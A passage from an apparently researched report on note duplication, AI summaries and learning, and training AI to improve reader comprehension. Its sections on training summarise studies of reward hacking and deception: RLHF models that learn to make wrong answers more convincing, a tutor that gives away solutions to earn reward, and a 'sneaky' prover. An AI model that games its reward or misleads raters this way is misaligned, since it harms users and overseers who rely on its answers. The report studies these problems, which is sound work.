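The evidence on note length comes from more than 100 million notes, but the evidence on errors in the intensive care unit comes from 173 notes. Nobody assessed whether those errors affected patients. Rule and colleagues did not link note length to patients' health either, and they point out that long, repetitive notes aren't harmful in themselves.

The evidence of harm is mainly individual cases, such as the missed heparin, and a few observational studies. Grattan and colleagues cite three that link heavy duplication to readmissions or infections caught in hospital. How sick the patients were could explain at least part of this link. Sicker patients stay longer and collect more notes, and Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in larger records. Sicker patients are also more likely to catch an infection or return to hospital, whatever their notes contain.

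Grattan and colleagues also cite evidence that readmissions fell after a ban on copying, although bans have not reduced copying for long. The fall in readmissions is more persuasive than a correlation, but a hospital that bans copying may make other improvements at the same time. Errors in medical records have also contributed to malpractice settlements, which shows that such errors can be serious but not how often copying causes them.

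Copied errors probably hurt patients sometimes, since doctors use these notes to make decisions. But the number harmed could be small, because doctors often know their patients, look at the drug chart directly and skip text they recognize as old.

### AI scribes and chart summaries

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In principle, it removes much of the need to copy, because it can write a new note from what people said that day. Grattan and colleagues find this promising but warn that intensive care is a difficult setting, with background noise, interruptions and several professionals talking on rounds. They write that scribes have not yet been shown to be safe and effective in such units, and they are running their own tests of the tools.

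A scribe would probably make different mistakes. If nobody mentions blood thinners on Wednesday, a scribe that works only from the conversation won't repeat Monday's statement, but it won't record the new drug either. The note might match the conversation and still omit what the surgeon needs. So a fair comparison with copying would have to count omissions and test what readers can find, as well as measure length.

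Software can also summarize a long chart. A careless summary might reduce the five notes in the example to "The patient does not take blood thinners". The surgeon would save time but lose the dates and identical wording that might have raised suspicion. Grattan and colleagues mention the related risk that language models could pick up errors from copied notes and spread them in new ways. A better system could read all 85 pages, which few doctors have time to do, and report at the top of its summary that the notes contradict the drug list.

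### How far the comparison with AI answers goes

Copied notes and long AI answers share some causes. Extra text takes almost no effort to produce, but it takes as long as ever to read. The people who reward length often don't use the text themselves. Insurers may pay more for a visit with a fuller note, and raters who prefer a finished answer can train a model to write one, as described in the section on training. In both cases, the reader can't tell from a confident sentence how carefully anyone checked it.

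Repetition can mislead users of chatbots too. Someone who asks the same chatbot a question five times and gets the same answer may feel they have confirmed it. But all five answers come from one model, so they are much weaker evidence than the same answer from five people who looked into the question separately.

But a copied sentence usually began with someone who saw the patient, and software can often trace it to the original note, whereas an AI answer can contain a claim that nobody ever checked. Copied notes also go wrong largely because they preserve old text. A new AI answer has no earlier version to preserve, unless the model relies on something from earlier in the conversation.

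The long reply and medical notes also differ in where their extra length comes from. A program could shorten many notes by hiding duplicated text, but that wouldn't help the dizzy patient from the first section, because the reply covers several possibilities without repetition.

Clinicians know that notes are bloated and, unlike most patients, have the training to spot an implausible statement. But a patient can ask a chatbot to shorten or explain its answer and get a reply in seconds, while a surgeon reading a colleague's note at night may have nobody to ask.

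### Learning from AI summaries and from web links

The closest experiments on ready-made answers compare people who read an AI summary with people who search the web. Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven of them, with 10,462 participants, in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They argue that finding sources, comparing them and putting the facts together deepens people's knowledge. A summary removes this work, so people may learn less from it even when it contains the same core facts.

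*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice. The ChatGPT users might have received worse information, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI summaries, to rule out differences between the two companies' products.

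The people who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, less original and more like other people's, and recipients were less likely to adopt it.

The second experiment is the most relevant to completeness. Both groups had the same facts available, so both formats would have scored the same on a check for missing content, but people did less with the facts when they came ready-made.

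Adding links to the summaries didn't solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with about 800 people, some of whom used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four of those users clicked on a link. The article treats this as a sign that people weren't motivated to learn more. They may also have thought the summary was good enough for their task, which was to write a letter to an imaginary friend.

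These results support the idea that a ready-made answer can discourage further inquiry, but they don't show that it creates an illusion of understanding. People who read summaries reported learning less, so they seem to have noticed at least part of the difference, but they still stopped inquiring.

The measures also have limits. Longer, more original advice isn't necessarily more accurate. Ten people who all advise a friend to plant tomatoes after the last frost may write similar letters because the advice is right. The advice also depends on people's effort, not just their knowledge. Participants weren't paid according to the quality of their advice, and the first experiments used imaginary situations, although Hedrih reports that the results held for subjects that mattered to participants personally. A comprehension test would better show whether people had learned less or only written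 less.

### Experiments that found no loss

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) compared a search engine with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. In the study, 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against before and after their research, and explained their own view at the end.

| Measure | Search engine | Chatbot |
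|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning (out of 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Perceived learning (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

The two groups learned about the same amount, although the chatbot group spent almost 50% longer on the task. The researchers suggest that people may have found the chatbot more engaging or needed the time to read its long replies.

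The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The chatbot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. Most participants had a university degree and probably knew many of the arguments already. The researchers had planned to count how many more arguments people listed the second time, but most people didn't repeat their first list, so the researchers counted new arguments instead. Some of those may have been arguments people knew from the start but hadn't mentioned.

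*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding test, with only 20 students. Each student had up to ten minutes with Google to learn how either the internet or the power grid works, and up to ten minutes with ChatGPT to learn about the other. They then used their notes to write essays, which two science teachers graded without knowing which tool the student had used for each one.

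The grades for depth were about the same. Grades for accuracy were higher after students used ChatGPT (4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.60), but accuracy was the only one of seven grades to differ significantly, so the difference could be due to chance. With 20 students, the study could also have missed a real difference in depth.

After ChatGPT's first answer, the students asked it to elaborate, use simpler terms or build on something it had written earlier. None of their Google searches referred back to an earlier result. A chatbot can therefore encourage questions when people have a reason to learn and time to ask.

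Students copied text in this study too. An automatic check found that, on average, 12.7% of the text in essays written after a Google search matched existing sources, compared with 1.9% after using ChatGPT. But three of the four essays that students had mostly copied from their notes came from the ChatGPT sessions. The check looks for text that already exists elsewhere, so it can easily miss sentences that a chatbot has just written. Someone who relied on the check could mistake copied AI text for the student's own synthesis.

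Time spent may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning, and their knowledge seemed shallower. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent more time than the search group, and Divekar and colleagues' students spent about the same time with both tools. Neither of these two studies found a loss. If time is the explanation, summaries do harm mainly by making it easy to stop early. Melumad and Yun would expect some loss even with equal time, because readers of a summary don't combine the sources themselves. An experiment that kept the time equal could distinguish between the two explanations.

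### Other evidence on summaries

Summaries can help people learn. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites research in which people remembered more from summarized texts than from full ones and were better at applying what they learned to related subjects. A reader with ten minutes may learn more from one clear page than from the first quarter of a long report.

The benefit may depend on reading skill. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which skilled readers understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts. The suggested reason is that the summaries omitted details those readers could have used. Such omissions may also explain some of the mixed results in the previous section.

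Results are more favourable, but very uncertain, when people use AI to study rather than read one summary. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of personalized learning aids built on language models, with 955 participants. On average, the aids raised knowledge test scores by 0.53 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. But results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which students who used ChatGPT reported greater engagement but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

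Outside experiments, people can use both a chatbot and a search engine. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied real browsing and found that people who took up language models later visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined the models with ordinary search. The researchers did not test what these people learned. But someone who reads a summary and then opens several sources does some of the comparison that Melumad and Yun think a summary discourages, and may find what the summary left out.

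## How comprehension could be measured and rewarded

A developer could reward a model for what its readers understand. People would read the model's drafts and take a test, and training would favour the drafts whose readers scored highest. These would often differ from the drafts that readers rate highest or ask the fewest questions about. But a model can learn to raise almost any test score without improving comprehension, and testing people is expensive. Language models can simulate readers much more cheaply, but so far they have been unreliable substitutes for people.

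### What to test

Suppose a clinic has an AI model write a letter to patients starting a beta blocker. They should take one tablet every morning and never stop suddenly. If their pulse is below 50, they should skip that day's tablet and phone the clinic.

The cheapest test is a set of questions with right and wrong answers, such as "What should you do if your pulse is 45?" A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, so the clinic pays mainly for readers' time. The answers show whether readers can find or remember particular facts, but not whether they misunderstood something the questions don't cover. A model trained on the scores could learn to explain only the tested points. The score might even rise if the model dropped an untested warning, because the other facts would be easier to find. Changing the questions often would make it harder for the model to learn which points are tested.

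Readers could instead explain the letter in their own words, as patients do in teach-back. This can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test, such as a belief that the new tablet replaces an older one. But someone has to score every explanation, which takes minutes instead of seconds. A model could also game this test with a slogan such as "Never miss, never stop", which is easy to repeat but wrong for a patient with a pulse of 45, who should skip a dose. If scorers only compare each explanation with the letter, the model could also omit difficult content so that readers have less to get wrong.

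Having readers carry out the task is the test closest to what the clinic wants. A nurse could give them a box of tablets and several pulse readings, then watch what they do. This would catch people who can recite the rule but not apply it, but it needs staff and equipment. Following patients at home would take weeks, and the results would also depend on side effects and the price of the tablets. A model rewarded on this test could write a bare checklist for the situations tested, leaving a patient who vomited after taking a tablet with no idea what to do. For some jobs, such as assembling a shelf, a checklist that works is enough.

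The clinic could also measure the gap between confidence and correctness by having readers rate how sure they are of each answer:

gap = average confidence − share of answers correct

If readers are 80% sure on average and 55% of their answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 25 percentage points. Measuring it requires only one extra rating per answer, and it helps to find people who have misunderstood something and won't ask about it. But it doesn't work as the only target. If a letter is so confusing that readers know they are guessing among four options, they may be 25% sure and 25% right, which is a gap of zero. A model could produce the same result by hedging every sentence until readers were unsure of everything.

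Explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question. With explanations, correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

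### Two drafts of one letter

Suppose the model writes two drafts of the beta blocker letter. Draft A is warm and reassuring and mentions the pulse rule once, near the end. Draft B starts with the pulse rule and tells patients to take their pulse every morning, so some write back to ask how. The clinic tests whether readers know what to do if their pulse is 45.

| Target | Draft A | Draft B | Training reinforces |
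|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 4.5 out of 5 | 4.1 out of 5 | A |
| Fewest readers with questions | 5% | 20% | A |
| Highest tested comprehension | 55% | 75% | B |

Every row has the same drafts and readers, so only the training target determines which kind of letter the model learns to write. A developer who trained on ratings and tracked the number of questions would find both encouraging, while reinforcing the draft that 45% of readers misunderstood.

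Rewarding a mix of ratings and comprehension helps if comprehension gets enough weight. As shares of the maximum, A's rating is 0.90 and B's is 0.82, so A leads by 0.08, while B leads by 0.20 in comprehension. In a weighted average of the two, A scores higher only if ratings get more than 0.20/0.28, or 71%, of the weight.

The table also understates B's advantage, because the clinic can answer questions. Suppose all 5 of the 100 readers who ask about A have misunderstood it, as have 15 of the 20 who ask about B. If the clinic's replies clear up every mistake, comprehension rises to 60% for A and 90% for B. Testing readers after they have had a chance to ask questions uses the same idea as double-turn preferences, which judge a reply by what happens next.

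### Raters who approve wrong answers

Preference training has produced a similar split between approval and correctness in experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used rewards that imitated human judgment, then paid people to decide whether the models' answers were right. People had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct decisions.

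| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests of each program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but their wrong answers became more convincing. When answering questions, they made up more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. On questions about passages, people also became more likely to be completely certain that a wrong answer was right.

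The programs are the closest parallel to draft A. After training, incorrect programs were more tangled and had fewer separate, labelled parts. People found the logic hard to follow and relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. People approved more programs than before training, even though the programs were harder to understand.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from imitating human judgment rather than from training in general. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

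### A simple reward

A reward for comprehension could have three parts:

R = C − aT − bE

C is the share of answers that readers get right, T is their average reading time in minutes, and E is the share of answers that are wrong although the reader was confident. The developer chooses a, the cost of a minute, and b, the extra penalty for a confident error. Here are the two drafts with invented reading times and errors, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.5:

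| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct, C | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Reading time in minutes, T | 2 | 3 |
| Confident errors, E | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward, R | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Draft B scores well above Draft A. Draft A would score higher only if the penalty per minute were more than 0.30, which would mean giving up 30 percentage points of comprehension to save readers one minute.

Penalizing reading time discourages the model from explaining everything at length in case the test covers it. People seem to make a similar trade-off when they read. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) models readers as choosing what to read and re-read to understand as much as possible with the least time and effort.

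The reward could still rise without readers understanding more. Someone who gives up on a letter after 20 seconds has a short reading time, so the clinic should mark their unanswered questions as wrong instead of leaving them out. The model could also add "individual circumstances vary" to every line of draft A until no reader felt sure of anything. Confident errors would fall to zero and the reward would rise from 0.36 to 0.51, although nobody had learned anything more. To prevent this, the clinic could count a correct answer only if the reader was sure enough to act on it. If half of the readers who answered correctly lost that certainty, the hedged draft's reward would drop to about 0.24.

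Some mistakes also matter more than others, so a wrong answer about stopping suddenly should carry a larger penalty than one about the clinic's opening hours. A clinician has to set the penalties.

### The price of testing people

In Google's experiment, simplification raised correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The number of answers needed in each group to detect a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

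n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For Google's figures, n = 7.84 × 0.496 / 0.00152, or about 2,560 answers per group.

| Difference to detect | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| 44.3% to 48.2% (Google's simplified texts) | 2,560 |
| 55% to 75% (drafts A and B) | 85 |
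| 53.7% to 80.3% (the German MRI report) | 45 |

The formula assumes that answers are independent, but one person's answers are correlated because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. If each person answers six questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the total number of answers has to be 1.5 times as large (1 + 5 × 0.1). Detecting Google's gain would then take 3,840 answers from 640 people in each group.

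Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 or $3 for each three-minute judgment. At those rates, the 5,120 independent answers for both groups would cost about $7,700 to $15,400. A company could easily afford that to check a finished model, but training may involve comparing thousands of pairs of drafts.

A reward model can learn from many comparisons even if each one is unreliable. Suppose one person reads draft A, another reads draft B, and each answers the pulse question. B's reader alone is right 34% of the time (0.75 × 0.45), and A's reader alone is right 14% of the time (0.55 × 0.25). The rest are ties. Excluding ties, B wins 71% of comparisons, which is a useful signal. With a difference as small as Google's, the better text would win only 54%, so the developer would need far more comparisons.

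### Simulated readers

A language model can answer thousands of test questions in place of human readers, without the need to recruit people or the risk of tiring them. Its answers are useful only if they resemble the ones those readers would give.

*Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 99 people recruited online. The models played readers of different ages, sexes and levels of education. Each person read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answered questions such as "Do you know your diagnosis?" The possible answers included "I don't know" and "Not provided".

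All four models tended to overestimate how easily people could find information, especially in longer summaries. On three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers examined most closely, almost always answered that it had identified the facts in question, while most people answered that the summary did not provide them. A hospital that relied on Sonnet 4.5 would have concluded that these summaries needed no changes. But on the questions about whether readers knew or could find something, Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer 83% of the time, compared with only 24% for Sonnet 4.5.

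When Sonnet played people with less education, it also underestimated how clear they found the summaries. The real readers' most common rating was "very clear" on three of the four summaries. A clinic needs to identify readers who feel sure but have missed something. Sonnet's simulated readers tended to show the opposite pattern, finding everything but feeling unsure.

The comparison has limits. The researchers did not mark the answers right or wrong, so some people may have overlooked facts that were there, and Sonnet may have inferred facts that were not. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which may have made them less likely to express doubt.

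A simulated reader may also know the answers before it reads the letter. Most language models have learned that stopping a beta blocker suddenly is dangerous. If a simulated reader already knows a share k of the answers and would learn a share c of the rest from the letter, its score is

score = k + (1 − k) × c

With k = 0.8, draft A scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.91 and draft B scores 0.95. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, and a small bias in the simulated reader could reverse their ranking.

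Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence of this problem in tests of explanations. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. Researchers judge an explanation of a classifier by how well it helps someone predict the classifier's decisions. When language models replaced people in these tests, they often predicted well without any explanation. On several sets of texts, they matched more than 70% of the classifier's decisions with only the task description and the category names. Explanations usually improved their predictions slightly, most clearly when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The models' predictions mostly seemed to come from what they already knew, though Poché and colleagues don't claim that the models ignored the explanations.

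Hiding the names of the categories created another loophole. When labels such as "Class_1" replaced the names of professions, the highest-scoring explanation only revealed which profession each label stood for, without describing how the classifier worked.

A clinic could reduce the problem by first testing the simulated reader without the letter, then counting only the improvement when it has the letter. It could also ask about facts the model could get only from the letter, such as the date of the patient's next appointment.

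Simulated readers can exaggerate benefits too. Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to both people and two language models. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The models received a wider range of explanations, so the comparison is rough. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random answers.

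AI ratings of explanations can be just as misleading. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models explain how to find a fault in an electrical circuit efficiently by choosing the test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. AI judges rated explanations produced this way above hand-written ones that had helped people learn other tasks in earlier research. The researchers then divided learners into three groups and analysed results from 144 learners. One group got AI explanations that human experts had picked from the top-rated ones, another got short explanations by experts, and the third only practised.

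The three groups did about equally well on circuits and on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. So the highly rated explanations gave no detectable advantage over practice alone, but the groups of 40 to 62 people were too small to rule out a modest one. In a later exploratory analysis, the short expert explanations helped people who had done well on their first attempt. Ai and colleagues suspect that the AI explanations were too long and complex for the task, a fault the AI judges did not penalize.

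Better simulated readers may be possible. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found that language models imitated real mathematics students poorly when only instructed to do so. They did much better after training on real conversations, though the imitation was still limited. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) instead models learning with equations, in which clearer text and more attention make a simulated learner more likely to take in a fact. The strengths of these effects are assumed rather than estimated from human data, so the simulated learner's results may not match any real reader's.

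For now, simulated readers are best suited to early screening, as Ma and colleagues also recommend. A clinic could use them to discard the worst of 50 drafts, then test the best few on people.

### Tutors trained on students' answers

Researchers have trained AI tutors by rewarding them for how well students answer questions, but the students were simulated. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a small tutor model discuss mathematics problems with another language model that played the student. After each conversation, the student tried to solve the problem with it still in view. The tutor's reward was higher the more often the student succeeded.

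The easiest way to earn that reward was to give away the solution, and the tutor did so in 89.5% of conversations. The researchers then subtracted a penalty when AI judges found that the tutor had revealed the answer or taught badly:

| Size of penalty | Improvement in student's success | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
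| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor that looked best when judged by students' answers was mostly giving them those answers. With a larger penalty, students solved fewer problems but did more of the work themselves.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, designed a harder test. The student had to solve a new problem of the same kind, and could see only its own side of the earlier conversation. The reward was based on the share of possible improvement that the student achieved:

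gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who went from 40% to 55% would have a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. If success fell, the reward was the plain difference. The tutor also got a fixed penalty if it stated anything false or gave away the solution.

With the new test alone, the tutor gave solutions away in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when the fixed penalty was also applied. The simulated student's gain was nearly the same either way (0.23 and 0.25). It improved about as much when it copied an answer as when it worked one out, so the reward did not discourage the tutor from giving solutions away. Human students might have shown a difference, because people usually remember less of what they only read than of what they produce themselves.

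The training also changed how the largest tutor taught. It asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, which resembles teach-back. It stopped giving them problems to try alone, perhaps because such practice helps only over several problems and each conversation covered just one. A reward for comprehension could lead a model to neglect long-term learning in the same way if readers were tested immediately after reading.

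A letter to a patient should give away the answer, so the penalty for doing so wouldn't suit it. The test would work better, since patients could put the letter away and decide what to do in a situation the letter doesn't use as an example.

### Training models to write checkable answers

A related approach rewards a model for answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call such answers legible. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but people with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes and took longer than before. Late in training, many solutions were unintelligible even when the answer was right.

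Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, including the prover's earlier attempts to fool it.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for convincing solutions that were wrong.

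The sneaky role matters because a prover rewarded only for being convincing could learn to mislead, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did. The game taught the verifier to resist misleading solutions, so the helpful solutions had to be easy to check. People benefited too, although the prover had trained only against a small model. After training, they could check the helpful solutions just as well as they could check the model's solutions from before training, and the helpful solutions were correct much more often.

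This is the best evidence so far that training against a simulated reader can help real ones. The results depended on the size of the simulated reader, the verifier. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller still made the training unstable. One as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. A simulated patient may likewise need to be much less capable than the model that writes the letter.

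Training for legibility lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover from the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution to be easier to check without changing the answer. The translator was right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

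A clinic could divide its work the same way, with one model deciding what the patient needs to know and another writing the letter. The check would have to be much broader than Kim and Lee's, which compared only final answers, because a letter can keep its main advice and still lose the warning about stopping suddenly.

Checking an answer also differs from understanding it. A careful reader can confirm each step of a calculation without being able to solve the next problem. A patient who receives a letter usually has nothing to check it against. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may misjudge even a check they have been told to make, and that an honest model may fail to answer a reasonable question well.

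### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a system to draw fewer questions from readers and then tested what the readers understood. Wen and colleagues trained a system on approval and measured whether people could spot errors. The tutoring experiments trained systems on simulated students' answers and did not test people. Together, the experiments make it plausible that training for fewer questions could reduce comprehension, but they don't show that it does.

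In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one model, one to draw as few questions from readers as possible and the other to raise readers' tested comprehension. They would randomly assign people to read letters from the original or one of the copies, and let them ask questions. Everyone would then take the same test, including those who had asked nothing. If readers of the copy trained for fewer questions understood less than readers of the original, that would support the argument in the first section. If they understood more, the rival hypothesis would look more plausible.
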